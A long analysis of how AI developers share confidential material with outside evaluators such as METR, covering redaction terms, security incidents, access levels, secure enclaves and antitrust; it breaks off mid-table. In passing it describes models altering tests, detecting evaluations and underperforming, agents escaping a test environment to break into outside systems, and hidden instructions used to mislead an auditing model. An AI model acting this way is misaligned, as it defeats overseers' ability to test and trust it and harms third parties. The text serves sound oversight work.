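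Anthropic confirmed in its reply that new evaluators work under a veto, since a right to sign off a report is a right to block it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) interprets the reply the same way. The practice has some justification, because an inexperienced evaluator can mistake a harmless quirk for a danger, but a right to comment on the draft or publish a reply would address that problem. OpenAI described something closer to plain redaction, but its answer leaves open who decides whether a cut is large enough to mention.

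Reuters also saw one contract that, according to Stan's summary, is already used by some laboratories and lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. That is more permissive than anything either company described in its reply. One contract can't show what is normal, and other clauses may limit the permission, but it suggests that at least some developers have accepted terms that others treat as impossible.

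Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news account *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that the team's tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. Under the publication terms Сизов describes, METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only within narrow categories fixed in advance,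 such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

The last of these rights is unusual, and it is valuable because it lets METR tell readers when a redaction had no good reason. If an evaluator may report only that a redaction exists, readers have to guess the motive. Anthropic still decides what to redact, and METR can object but not overrule it. The categories also look narrower than the September proposal, which would have let Anthropic redact anything "proprietary". It is less certain how narrow they are in practice, because Anthropic gave them as examples, and the same announcement names computing and training information as commercially sensitive.

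### Terms and redactions in METR's reviews

METR's earlier work shows how such rights operate. Three of its reviews comment on documents that Anthropic wrote: *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026). Sabotage risk is the risk that a model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe. METR wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* itself, using material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In November 2026, it published the assessment of research at Anthropic together with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

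| Work | What METR saw | Who could withhold what | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 pilot review | drafts with and without redactions; further evidence in writing and in conversation | Anthropic, from its own report | that it had read the unredacted draft |
| March 2026 review | the unredacted report, including five passages cut from the public version; answers to more than two dozen questions | Anthropic, from its own report | its view of the redactions, judged by stated criteria |
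| February–March 2026 pilot | internal models with their reasoning, and non-public evidence, at four companies | each company approved which non-public evidence appeared | that the companies had no editorial control |
| May 2026 review | Anthropic's report and some of the evidence behind it | Anthropic, from its own report | that it had no redactions to comment on, but much of the evidence was non-public |
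| November 2026 assessment | internal data, and staff interviews | Anthropic, any non-public information in METR's text | that most of the evidence it found most informative was gone |
| November 2026 review | a private version of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic, any non-public information in METR's text | that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions |

When a developer redacts its own report, the evaluator reads both versions and can tell the public whether the cuts matter. But when METR writes the report, the developer cuts METR's own argument, and no other outsider reads the full text to judge whether the cuts were fair. Deeper access has thus come with redactions that are harder to check independently. This is partly unavoidable, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more of it in its draft.

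The four-company pilot used company approval instead of redaction. According to METR's announcement of the results, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the non-public evidence that could be published. This probably helped bring four competitors into one exercise, since none of them had to fear that a secret would be published because its lawyers missed it. The drawback is that evidence that makes a company look bad stays private unless the company approves its release.

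The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much a company withholds, because the company can leave sensitive material out of the document altogether. For the May 2026 review, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions. Yet the report relied heavily on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, and the public saw only summaries of their results. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects with Anthropic, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

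The November assessment was the most thorough of the six and lost the most evidence. METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

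Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that they included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

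The main measurement that remains public is an index of benchmark scores, which METR used to estimate that Anthropic's recent progress was 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Readers would probably need the evidence that Anthropic removed to judge whether the true figure is closer to 1.4 or 2.

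The right Anthropic used here was also much wider than the one it had announced in October. It covered any non-public information, including evidence about the pace of research, which is neither customer data nor legal advice. One likely reason is that METR's team had started work two months before the announcement. A fair test of the October terms will be whether less is removed from the next assessment.

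Access nevertheless revealed information that no outsider could have learned from public documents. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less confidently and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic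 had broad redaction rights but allowed this unwelcome finding to be published.

### What a redaction statement can and cannot prove

After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, a reader asked whether the redactions had affected the results. Lucas Sato replied on the forum LessWrong that METR had removed details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He wrote that none of these cuts affected METR's conclusions.

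A statement like this lets a reader who trusts METR treat the published argument as complete. The November statement instead warns readers that they are seeing the weaker part of the case. Mowshowitz inferred from it that METR had a stronger argument than the benchmark estimates it could show. Redaction statements also give a company some reason to cut less next time, because they can draw attention to the cuts. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both put Anthropic's cuts in their headlines.

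A redaction statement can show that the developer used its right to redact and whether the evaluator considers the missing material important, but readers must take the evaluator's word that it understood the material correctly. In November, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A second expert might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and the statement, however it was worded, couldn't show which of them was right.

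The statement also does not cover material the evaluator never saw. If the developer of the sample file had shown METR a tidy summary of the incident and withheld the original report, METR could still state truthfully that no redaction had affected its conclusions. The only protections against this are the scope of the evaluator's access and its freedom to talk to staff who might mention the original report. A careful statement would therefore list what the evaluator requested but did not receive, as well as what the developer removed from the draft.

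Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. She adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Alignment benchmarks exist, but a company's training may have taught its models only to do well on them. Without an agreed method, an evaluator's verdict rests on judgment, and a field cannot develop safety standards from judgments that nobody else can examine.

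An investor can accept a financial auditor's short opinion without reading the invoices because accountants largely agree on how to turn invoices into accounts. AI evaluators have no such agreement, so readers lose more from each redaction. Anthropic responds that some of the evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that evaluators can share other evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. This is a reasonable argument for not publishing a training method, but a weaker one for withholding it from a second qualified evaluator, who could read the same unredacted file and publish only whether they agree.

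Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the November assessment. He also repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A confidentiality agreement would not excuse the company from complying, because private parties cannot exempt themselves by contract from a lawful demand for evidence. Lawmakers, who have no stake in the arrangement, could read the full report without publishing it and at least say whether they found the redactions reasonable.

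### Access that a developer can withdraw

Contract terms also explain part of the dispute over whether evaluators are independent. Anthropic's announcement requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting the financial requirements. It is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In August 2026 METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. By contrast, Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September.

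An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also objects to METR's staffing and its employees' friendships with people at AI companies, which no contract could fix. The point about revocation is sound. Anthropic itself compared the October arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but banks have no power to remove those examiners.

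An evaluator can still be useful when a developer can revoke its access. METR published a finding in November that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and it kept working with several developers through years of mixed verdicts. A developer that cut off METR's access after a bad report would also attract more attention than the report. But METR's reputation gives it this protection, and a newer evaluator has much less of a reputation. Under the practice that Anthropic described to Reuters, a newer firm also has to submit its reports for sign-off until Anthropic decides that the firm understands the models. The firm will know that it can earn the right to publish without sign-off by not causing trouble, whether or not anyone at Anthropic intends this.

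Better drafting would remove some of the pressure. A contract could run for a fixed term, require several months' notice, oblige the developer to give its reasons publicly if it ends the arrangement early, and let the evaluator publish whatever it had already found. None of these terms would disclose any additional secrets, so a developer that refuses them is protecting its control over the relationship and can't justify the refusal by citing trade secrecy. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have an auditor. This will also help, because they will be able to replace an auditor but not go without one.

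### What developers owe to customers and suppliers

Some of the confidential information in a developer's files comes from business customers, who put source code, contracts and medical notes through its AI models. Their agreements with the developer usually allow it to share this material only with listed recipients, such as subcontractors who accept the same duty of confidentiality. An evaluator doesn't fit easily into that list, because the customer hired the developer to run a model and didn't ask anyone to inspect it. If the material includes personal data that the developer handles on the customer's behalf, European data-protection law also requires the customer's authorisation before the developer brings in another processor.

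Suppliers have similar rights. Contracts with cloud companies and chip makers can cover prices, delivery dates and hardware details, and some of this would appear in a table of the computing power used for a training run.

A developer's confidentiality duties to its customers, unlike most redaction clauses, limit access as well as publication. A developer that gives an evaluator a customer's files may break its contract even if the evaluator publishes nothing. Among the categories in Anthropic's October terms, the case for secrecy is strongest for customer data, because secrecy there protects someone other than the company under review.

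Still, the developer writes its own standard terms. It can add contracted evaluators to the list of permitted recipients, tell customers about the change, and apply it to every new agreement. A developer that cites customer confidentiality for years without ever changing its terms is choosing to keep the barrier. Some large customers will refuse the change, and old contracts will run for years. For these contracts, the developer can replace names and identifying details before it shares a file, or ask for permission in the few cases that matter.

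### The sample file

The weights, item (a), cause few problems under a confidentiality agreement. The scope clause can let the evaluator run the model without copying it, and nobody would expect a published report to include the weights.

A developer can show an evaluator the training method, item (b), on the understanding that the details will not be published. The evaluator might then write that the scoring rule caused the cheating, that the developer had removed the description of the rule, and that the evaluator's conclusion depended on that description. Readers would know where the fault lay but could not check the reasoning. It is debatable whether the October terms would allow this removal, because a scoring rule is part of training, not of a model's architecture.

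The developer needs the customer's permission to share the reasoning transcripts, item (c). Redacting them can destroy the evidence, because the model may have altered tests that belonged to the customer. If the developer blanks out the customer's code, the evaluator can't see the code that the model's reasoning refers to. If the customer refuses permission, the developer can give the model a similar task on invented code and let the evaluator watch. This would show whether the model still cheats, but not what happened during the trial.

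The redaction clause determines how much of the incident report, item (d), the evaluator can publish. If the clause covers only a list of narrow categories, the developer could remove its lawyers' advice and the customer's name, and the evaluator could publish the timeline, who knew about the cheating and what the company changed. If the clause covers any non-public information, the developer could remove all of that too. An evaluator with a right to comment on redactions could then tell the public that an important incident report existed and that the company had kept its contents private.

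## Security risks, and ways to give access without handing over the material

A confidentiality agreement binds only the people who sign it, so a developer can trust an evaluator's honesty completely and still worry that someone will break into the evaluator's computers and steal confidential material. This risk deserves more weight than the loss of a trade secret, because a theft could hurt people who have no connection with the developer. It also has better remedies, since most tests only require an evaluator to use a model, and engineers have several ways to allow that without giving the evaluator a copy.

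### Security and commercial secrecy

A competitor could profit from a developer's commercial secrets, while an attacker could do harm with its security secrets, such as a phrase that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the developer would still want secrecy if it had no competitors.

Giving outside overseers access carries three security risks. Somebody may steal a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. Dangerous knowledge, such as a working method for getting past a filter, may leak. Attackers may also take over the overseer's systems and use whatever access the developer has given the overseer.

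The best-known leak of model weights shared with outsiders happened in 2023. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recounts that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The research organisation RAND has since defined five security levels for protecting weights. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, the top two aim to keep out highly sophisticated attackers, including states. A small nonprofit can't realistically build such defences for a few weeks of testing, which is a sound reason not to send it the weights.

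### Incidents at evaluators and contractors

Evaluators do attract attackers. METR (2026) described in detail its two security near-misses that year. In March, a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The app on the server, much of it written by AI, had a flaw that silently turned off the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key, the secret string that lets a program call a developer's models. The key worked only on public models, but over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice because it was accustomed to heavy use and odd error messages, and because the credits had no spending limit.

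In May, METR learned from a tip that attackers had targeted it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach frontier models. They scanned its new services, tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything private.

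Two near-misses at one unusually candid organisation aren't enough to estimate how often evaluators lose data. The account is also METR's own, though an outside security firm checked the March findings. One failure began in a side project and the other on a public website. METR keeps its most sensitive category of company information, which includes training processes and internal incidents, behind separate barriers, and found no evidence that anyone had accessed that information.

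Developers have had similar trouble with their own contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a security flaw had let a few contractors at data-labelling firms obtain an API key. They used it to run models that their jobs did not involve, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They had access to that model for about two weeks, without the filters that block biological-weapons questions. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

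The same disclosure covered a much larger lapse, in which the biological filters did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors had screened them, often poorly. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. The six METR employees who received employee-like access in October see far more sensitive material than those contractors did, but a group that small is much easier to screen and watch.

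Even trivial facts can help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that one group found the model by guessing its online location from Anthropic's naming conventions. The group had learned these conventions from a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI.

An evaluator's mistake can also give a model unintended access to outside systems. In August 2026, Meta said that Irregular had misconfigured a test and accidentally given Meta's model Muse Spark access to the internet, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026). The model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Developers therefore have reason to ask how an evaluator isolates the models it tests, as well as how it stores secrets.

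### How METR protects what it receives

METR uses six confidentiality levels, ranging from public information to material that only one project's team can see. It puts the level at the front of the names of documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember it, and its software blocks staff from sharing a document outside METR unless someone has marked it for release. For each unreleased model, METR makes a separate copy of its testing code that only the people on that evaluation can open, and only they can query the model or see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR logs any slips.

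METR's technical controls are those of a careful technology company. Staff log in with a method that resists fake login pages, mostly from pre-approved computers that run only approved programs. Monitoring software looks for unusual behaviour and escalates any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets continuing feedback from outside experts.

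METR published this description in February 2026, a month before the theft of the key. The controls failed to prevent the theft because the researcher had put a METR key on a personal server that METR did not manage. METR has since hired a security lead, tightened its rules on outside machines, started reviewing researchers' apps before they go public, added spending alerts where it can, and separated its public websites from its internal systems. A drawback of strict separation is that colleagues outside a project can't check its work.

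### Export rules and other legal limits

Export controls can also limit access. Under the U.S. Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Sharing can include discussing the material or letting the person see it on a screen. If exporting the technology to that country requires a licence, the developer must obtain one before the evaluator sees it, even if the evaluator has signed a confidentiality agreement. The rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents or to published information.

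Export controls on AI models have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added to its control list the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025, days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Frontier models can still fall under export law, because the department can notify an individual company that particular exports need a licence. METR's categories reflect this uncertainty by treating any model under government access restrictions as sensitive. A developer has to check the rules for each model, and for each evaluator's nationality, on the day it gives access.

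The form of access also matters. A foreign evaluator who sends questions to a model and reads the answers does not normally receive its weights or source code, but one who reads the training code on a screen may be receiving technology. The answers can also be a problem if they describe how to produce a controlled pathogen, for example. Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons may fall under classification law, which restricts the work to people with security clearances.

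Export law can therefore bar a developer from showing certain material to certain people. The developer can often resolve this by applying for a licence or agreeing on who joins the team. It can't cite deemed exports as a reason to turn away a team of only U.S. citizens.

### How deep a test has to go

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match each to a standard named in the code. These levels describe what an evaluator may see and do, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade the confidence an audit deserves.

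| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | answers and full reasoning from unreleased versions, including versions with safeguards off; basic facts about training data; details of safeguards | obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | best practice |
| AL2 | also further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind each word, and the methods of internal tests | a more reliable estimate of the worst the model can do | state of the art |
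| AL3 | also a full view of the model's internal calculations, a detailed breakdown of training data, and complete internal test reports | hidden abilities and deliberate underperformance | more innovative |

Charnock and colleagues assume at least 20 business days for all three levels, the period described in the code as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. In January 2026 they wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried the deepest methods on closed models. They matched the levels to the code based on their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

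Deeper access matters more when models can detect that they are being tested. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers might then see better behaviour than the model would show in ordinary use. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need to examine a model's internal workings, because its written reasoning does not always show that it has detected the test.

However, more access does not always produce a better test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each could see, how many questions it could ask and how much computing capacity it had. Extra questions and capacity helped more than deeper access in measuring unfair treatment of two groups. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off a response to one input as the response to another. Some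 access to internal layers was crucial for detecting lies by four open language models, but going deeper did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The experiments did not cover dangerous abilities, and the models were far smaller than frontier ones. Still, the results suggest that a developer unwilling to open the whole model could offer a narrow view of its internals and more time or computing power.

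### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

For the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated eight kinds of access against seven security risks and one outcome, the use of a model to cause real harm. Part of their matrix appears below. A dash means they saw no relevant risk.

| Access given | Theft of the model | Copying of the method | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
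|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | medium | low | high | low |
| Reading the model's internals | high | medium | medium | high |
| Changing the model's internals | medium | – | high | medium |
| Training data | – | high | low | high |
| Test data and results | – | medium | medium | high |
| The developer's computing systems | medium | low | low | medium |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because someone could plant a hidden flaw that affects every later user. They also single out stolen credentials and accounts that stay open after the work ends, since these make every other risk worse.

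The matrix makes it harder for a developer to refuse all access by citing "security" in general terms. If an evaluator wants to read test results, the relevant risk is careless storage, not theft of the weights. But the ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and many of their real examples come from outside AI evaluation. Google supported the project, which did not consider government testers.

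### Controlled interfaces

The simplest way to give an evaluator access without handing over the model is to keep the weights on the developer's servers. The developer opens an account for the evaluator, chooses which versions of the model the account can use, and switches on extra outputs such as the model's full reasoning. The evaluator sends questions over the internet and receives only the model's outputs. The developer records the traffic and closes the account on an agreed date.

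This kind of interface can support all the model access in AL1 and much of AL2. It can also provide parts of AL3, because the server can calculate an internal measurement and return the result without releasing the weights. The main demand on the developer is staff time. The evaluator loses privacy, since the developer can read every test question. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that people can't fully trust an evaluation's independence or results without this privacy. A developer might train its next model on the questions, perhaps by accident, and the model would then score well because it had seen them before.

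Anyone who steals an evaluator's key can use the interface as if they were the evaluator, as METR found in March. An expiry date or a spending limit would have reduced the losses from that theft. Someone with access could also record a very large number of answers and train a copycat model on them, although the developer can watch for this pattern and cap the number of questions.

### On-site rooms and developer-issued machines

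Much of the evidence an auditor needs consists of documents and conversations with staff, which an interface to the model can't supply. A developer can set up a reading room where visitors read incident reports and source code and question staff about what they find. The developer screens and escorts the visitors and gives them temporary accounts on computers that cannot copy files to outside devices. It records which files they open and closes the accounts when they leave.

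Developers can keep some of this control outside the room by issuing laptops to evaluators. They can block copying, log activity and erase the machines remotely, so evaluators can work for months without storing secrets on their own systems. METR's team at Anthropic has such equipment.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that an outsider may be unable to repeat a developer's tests exactly if the tests depend on infrastructure that the developer cannot share securely. On-site access also addresses this objection from developers, because an evaluator can watch the developer rerun the test on the original system.

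Working on site requires travel and staff time, and evaluators lose some independence. The developer can see which leads they follow on a monitored machine, and they may not be able to install their own tools. Access can also be narrow. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions and could not query the main model involved. The two sides had agreed on the seven questions in advance, and no security technology required that limit.

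### Confidential computing

With an interface or a reading room, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to look at the evaluator's tests or substitute a different model. Confidential computing reduces the need for trust on both sides by running the test inside a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts the memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that worked this way. Their procedure, slightly simplified, has five steps:

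1. One party rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off but gets no view of what is inside.
2. The chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs it with a key that derives from secrets built in at the factory. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator sends in its encrypted questions and any code for analysing the answers.
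4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may black out proprietary passages, but a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot in August. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, used unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own questions. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class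 AI model*.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements, code review and coordination between the parties. They used a single graphics chip, but the largest frontier models would need protected clusters of many chips.

The pilot protected Google better than it protected the evaluators. In theory, the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's privacy. But Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report used to confirm what software was running. The evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code or check it all against the approved list, because some of it stayed proprietary. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The questions were probably safer than they would have been on an ordinary interface, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.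 Running the test on another company's cloud would improve the arrangement.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a design in which the enclave signs the test results and posts them to a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one the auditors tested.

The Gemini pilot let evaluators ask questions in private but not examine the model's internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, suggests using an enclave for internal access too. Evaluators would request internal measurements through a standard interface that never shows the raw weights, and a filter would control what left the enclave. The proposal describes the hardware as ready, but the measurement interface still needs to be built and tested.

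Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried a related design on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the enclave made deep inspection 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Inspection slows more because the tool makes the main processor send the graphics chip many small instructions, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. The inspection tool added more time than the encryption did. In one comparison, a task that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. That is nearly a fivefold increase, which would still be manageable for a few important tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company sells the enclave service, but their published figures show the slowdown clearly.

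### What a filter can stop

A filter on what leaves an enclave protects model weights well because the files are so large. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model the size of GLM-5.1 would take up about 744 gigabytes. If the filter released at most 100 megabytes a day, a thief would need about 20 years to extract them all.

A size limit does little to protect small secrets, because a training idea or a phrase that defeats a safeguard fits in one sentence. To stop those, the filter would have to assess the meaning of the text or release only fixed outputs such as scores. Fixed outputs make investigation difficult. An evaluator who learns that a model cheated in 8% of runs will want to read some of those runs, which is impossible if the filter releases only percentages.

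If the developer can tighten the filter after seeing the results, it has in effect a right to redact them, and readers would not know what had been blocked. Both sides should agree on the filter's rules before the test and change them only by agreement.

### What people remember

None of these designs can make a person forget what she has read, and bans on working for rivals only partly solve this problem. A developer can reduce it by showing each person only what the task requires. For instance, it could let one team member read the method and have the others work from that person's conclusions, but the team would then have to rely on one person's judgment.

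What evaluators remember will matter more if they start to study how developers train their models. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It calls for outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training, and the reward signals it received. Reviewers could hardly do this work without learning the developer's training methods.

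*Auditor in a box* discusses replacing the human go-between with a trusted language model in a sealed environment. The model could read both sides' secrets and return only an agreed answer, and the operator could then delete everything the model had seen. This might suit narrow factual questions, such as whether more than twenty people had opened the weights in a given month. It is less suitable for judging whether a safety argument is convincing, because nobody could examine the model's reasoning without seeing the secrets. A dishonest developer might also hide instructions in its documents to mislead the model.

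### The sample file

The weights, item (a), never need to leave the developer's servers or a jointly approved enclave. An evaluator or government tester can run the model through a controlled interface and request selected internal measurements if its answers alone don't show whether it still cheats. Security doesn't justify refusing to let them run the model, though it is a good reason to refuse them a copy.

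An enclave helps little with the training method, item (b), because an auditor has to understand the method to judge whether it caused the cheating. The auditor could read it in a supervised room or on a company laptop. That would prevent the theft of files, but the auditor would still remember the main idea. A foreign auditor might also need a licence if export rules covered the technology at the time.

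An enclave could search the reasoning transcripts, item (c), and return only a count of those in which the model planned to alter its tests. The evaluator would not see the customer's data, although the customer's contract might still require permission for this new use. If the count was high, the developer could ask the customer to release a few transcripts for a person to read.

The incident report, item (d), probably contains little that would help an attacker, apart from its description of the weakness that let the model change its tests. The developer could keep that passage out of wider circulation until it had fixed the weakness. An auditor or insurer could read the rest on a screen in the developer's office without taking a copy. The timeline and the names of those who knew may be embarrassing but pose no obvious security risk.

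## Antitrust law when one evaluator serves competing developers

Experienced evaluators are scarce, so the same few, such as METR, tend to work for several competing developers. Antitrust law (competition law in Europe) limits what competitors may tell each other, directly or through a go-between. It hardly affects what a developer shows its own evaluator, but can matter a great deal once that information reaches a rival.

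### When an exchange of information is unlawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, so a company acting alone can't violate it. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as per se violations, without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the agreement harms competition in a particular market and whether its benefits to competition make up for the harm.

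An exchange of information can be evidence that competitors agreed to fix prices. Even without a price-fixing agreement, an agreement to exchange information can be unlawful if competitors compete less as a result. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that exchanging price data is not a per se violation, because it sometimes makes a market more competitive. The Court said to consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. An exchange is more likely to harm competition when a market has only a few large sellers, who can easily watch and respond to each other. The risk is also higher if the information is recent, identifies individual companies and is unavailable to customers.

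Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies that have not reached an agreement knowingly cooperate instead of competing. If the object of the conduct is to restrict competition, the European Commission does not have to prove that it had any effect. The leading case, *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), concerned five Dutch mobile operators that met once and discussed cutting what they paid their dealers. The EU's Court of Justice held that one meeting can be enough for a concerted practice, and that a company that stays in the market is presumed to use what it heard unless it proves otherwise. Article 101(3) allows a restriction that brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Companies have to judge for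 themselves whether a restriction meets these conditions.

Company lawyers are cautious because antitrust penalties are large. In the United States, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Why a release date is riskier than a test result

Competition depends partly on uncertainty. A developer that doesn't know when its rival will release a model has reason to release its own soon and at a low price. If it learns that the rival is short of computing capacity and won't release anything for four months, it can delay its own release and keep its price high. This harms customers even though the two companies never agreed on anything beyond exchanging information.

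If the developer learns instead that the rival's model alters its tests, it will probably check its own model for the same fault. That may improve its product, and the developer still has to guess at the rival's plans.

| What a rival learns | What it could do with the information | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
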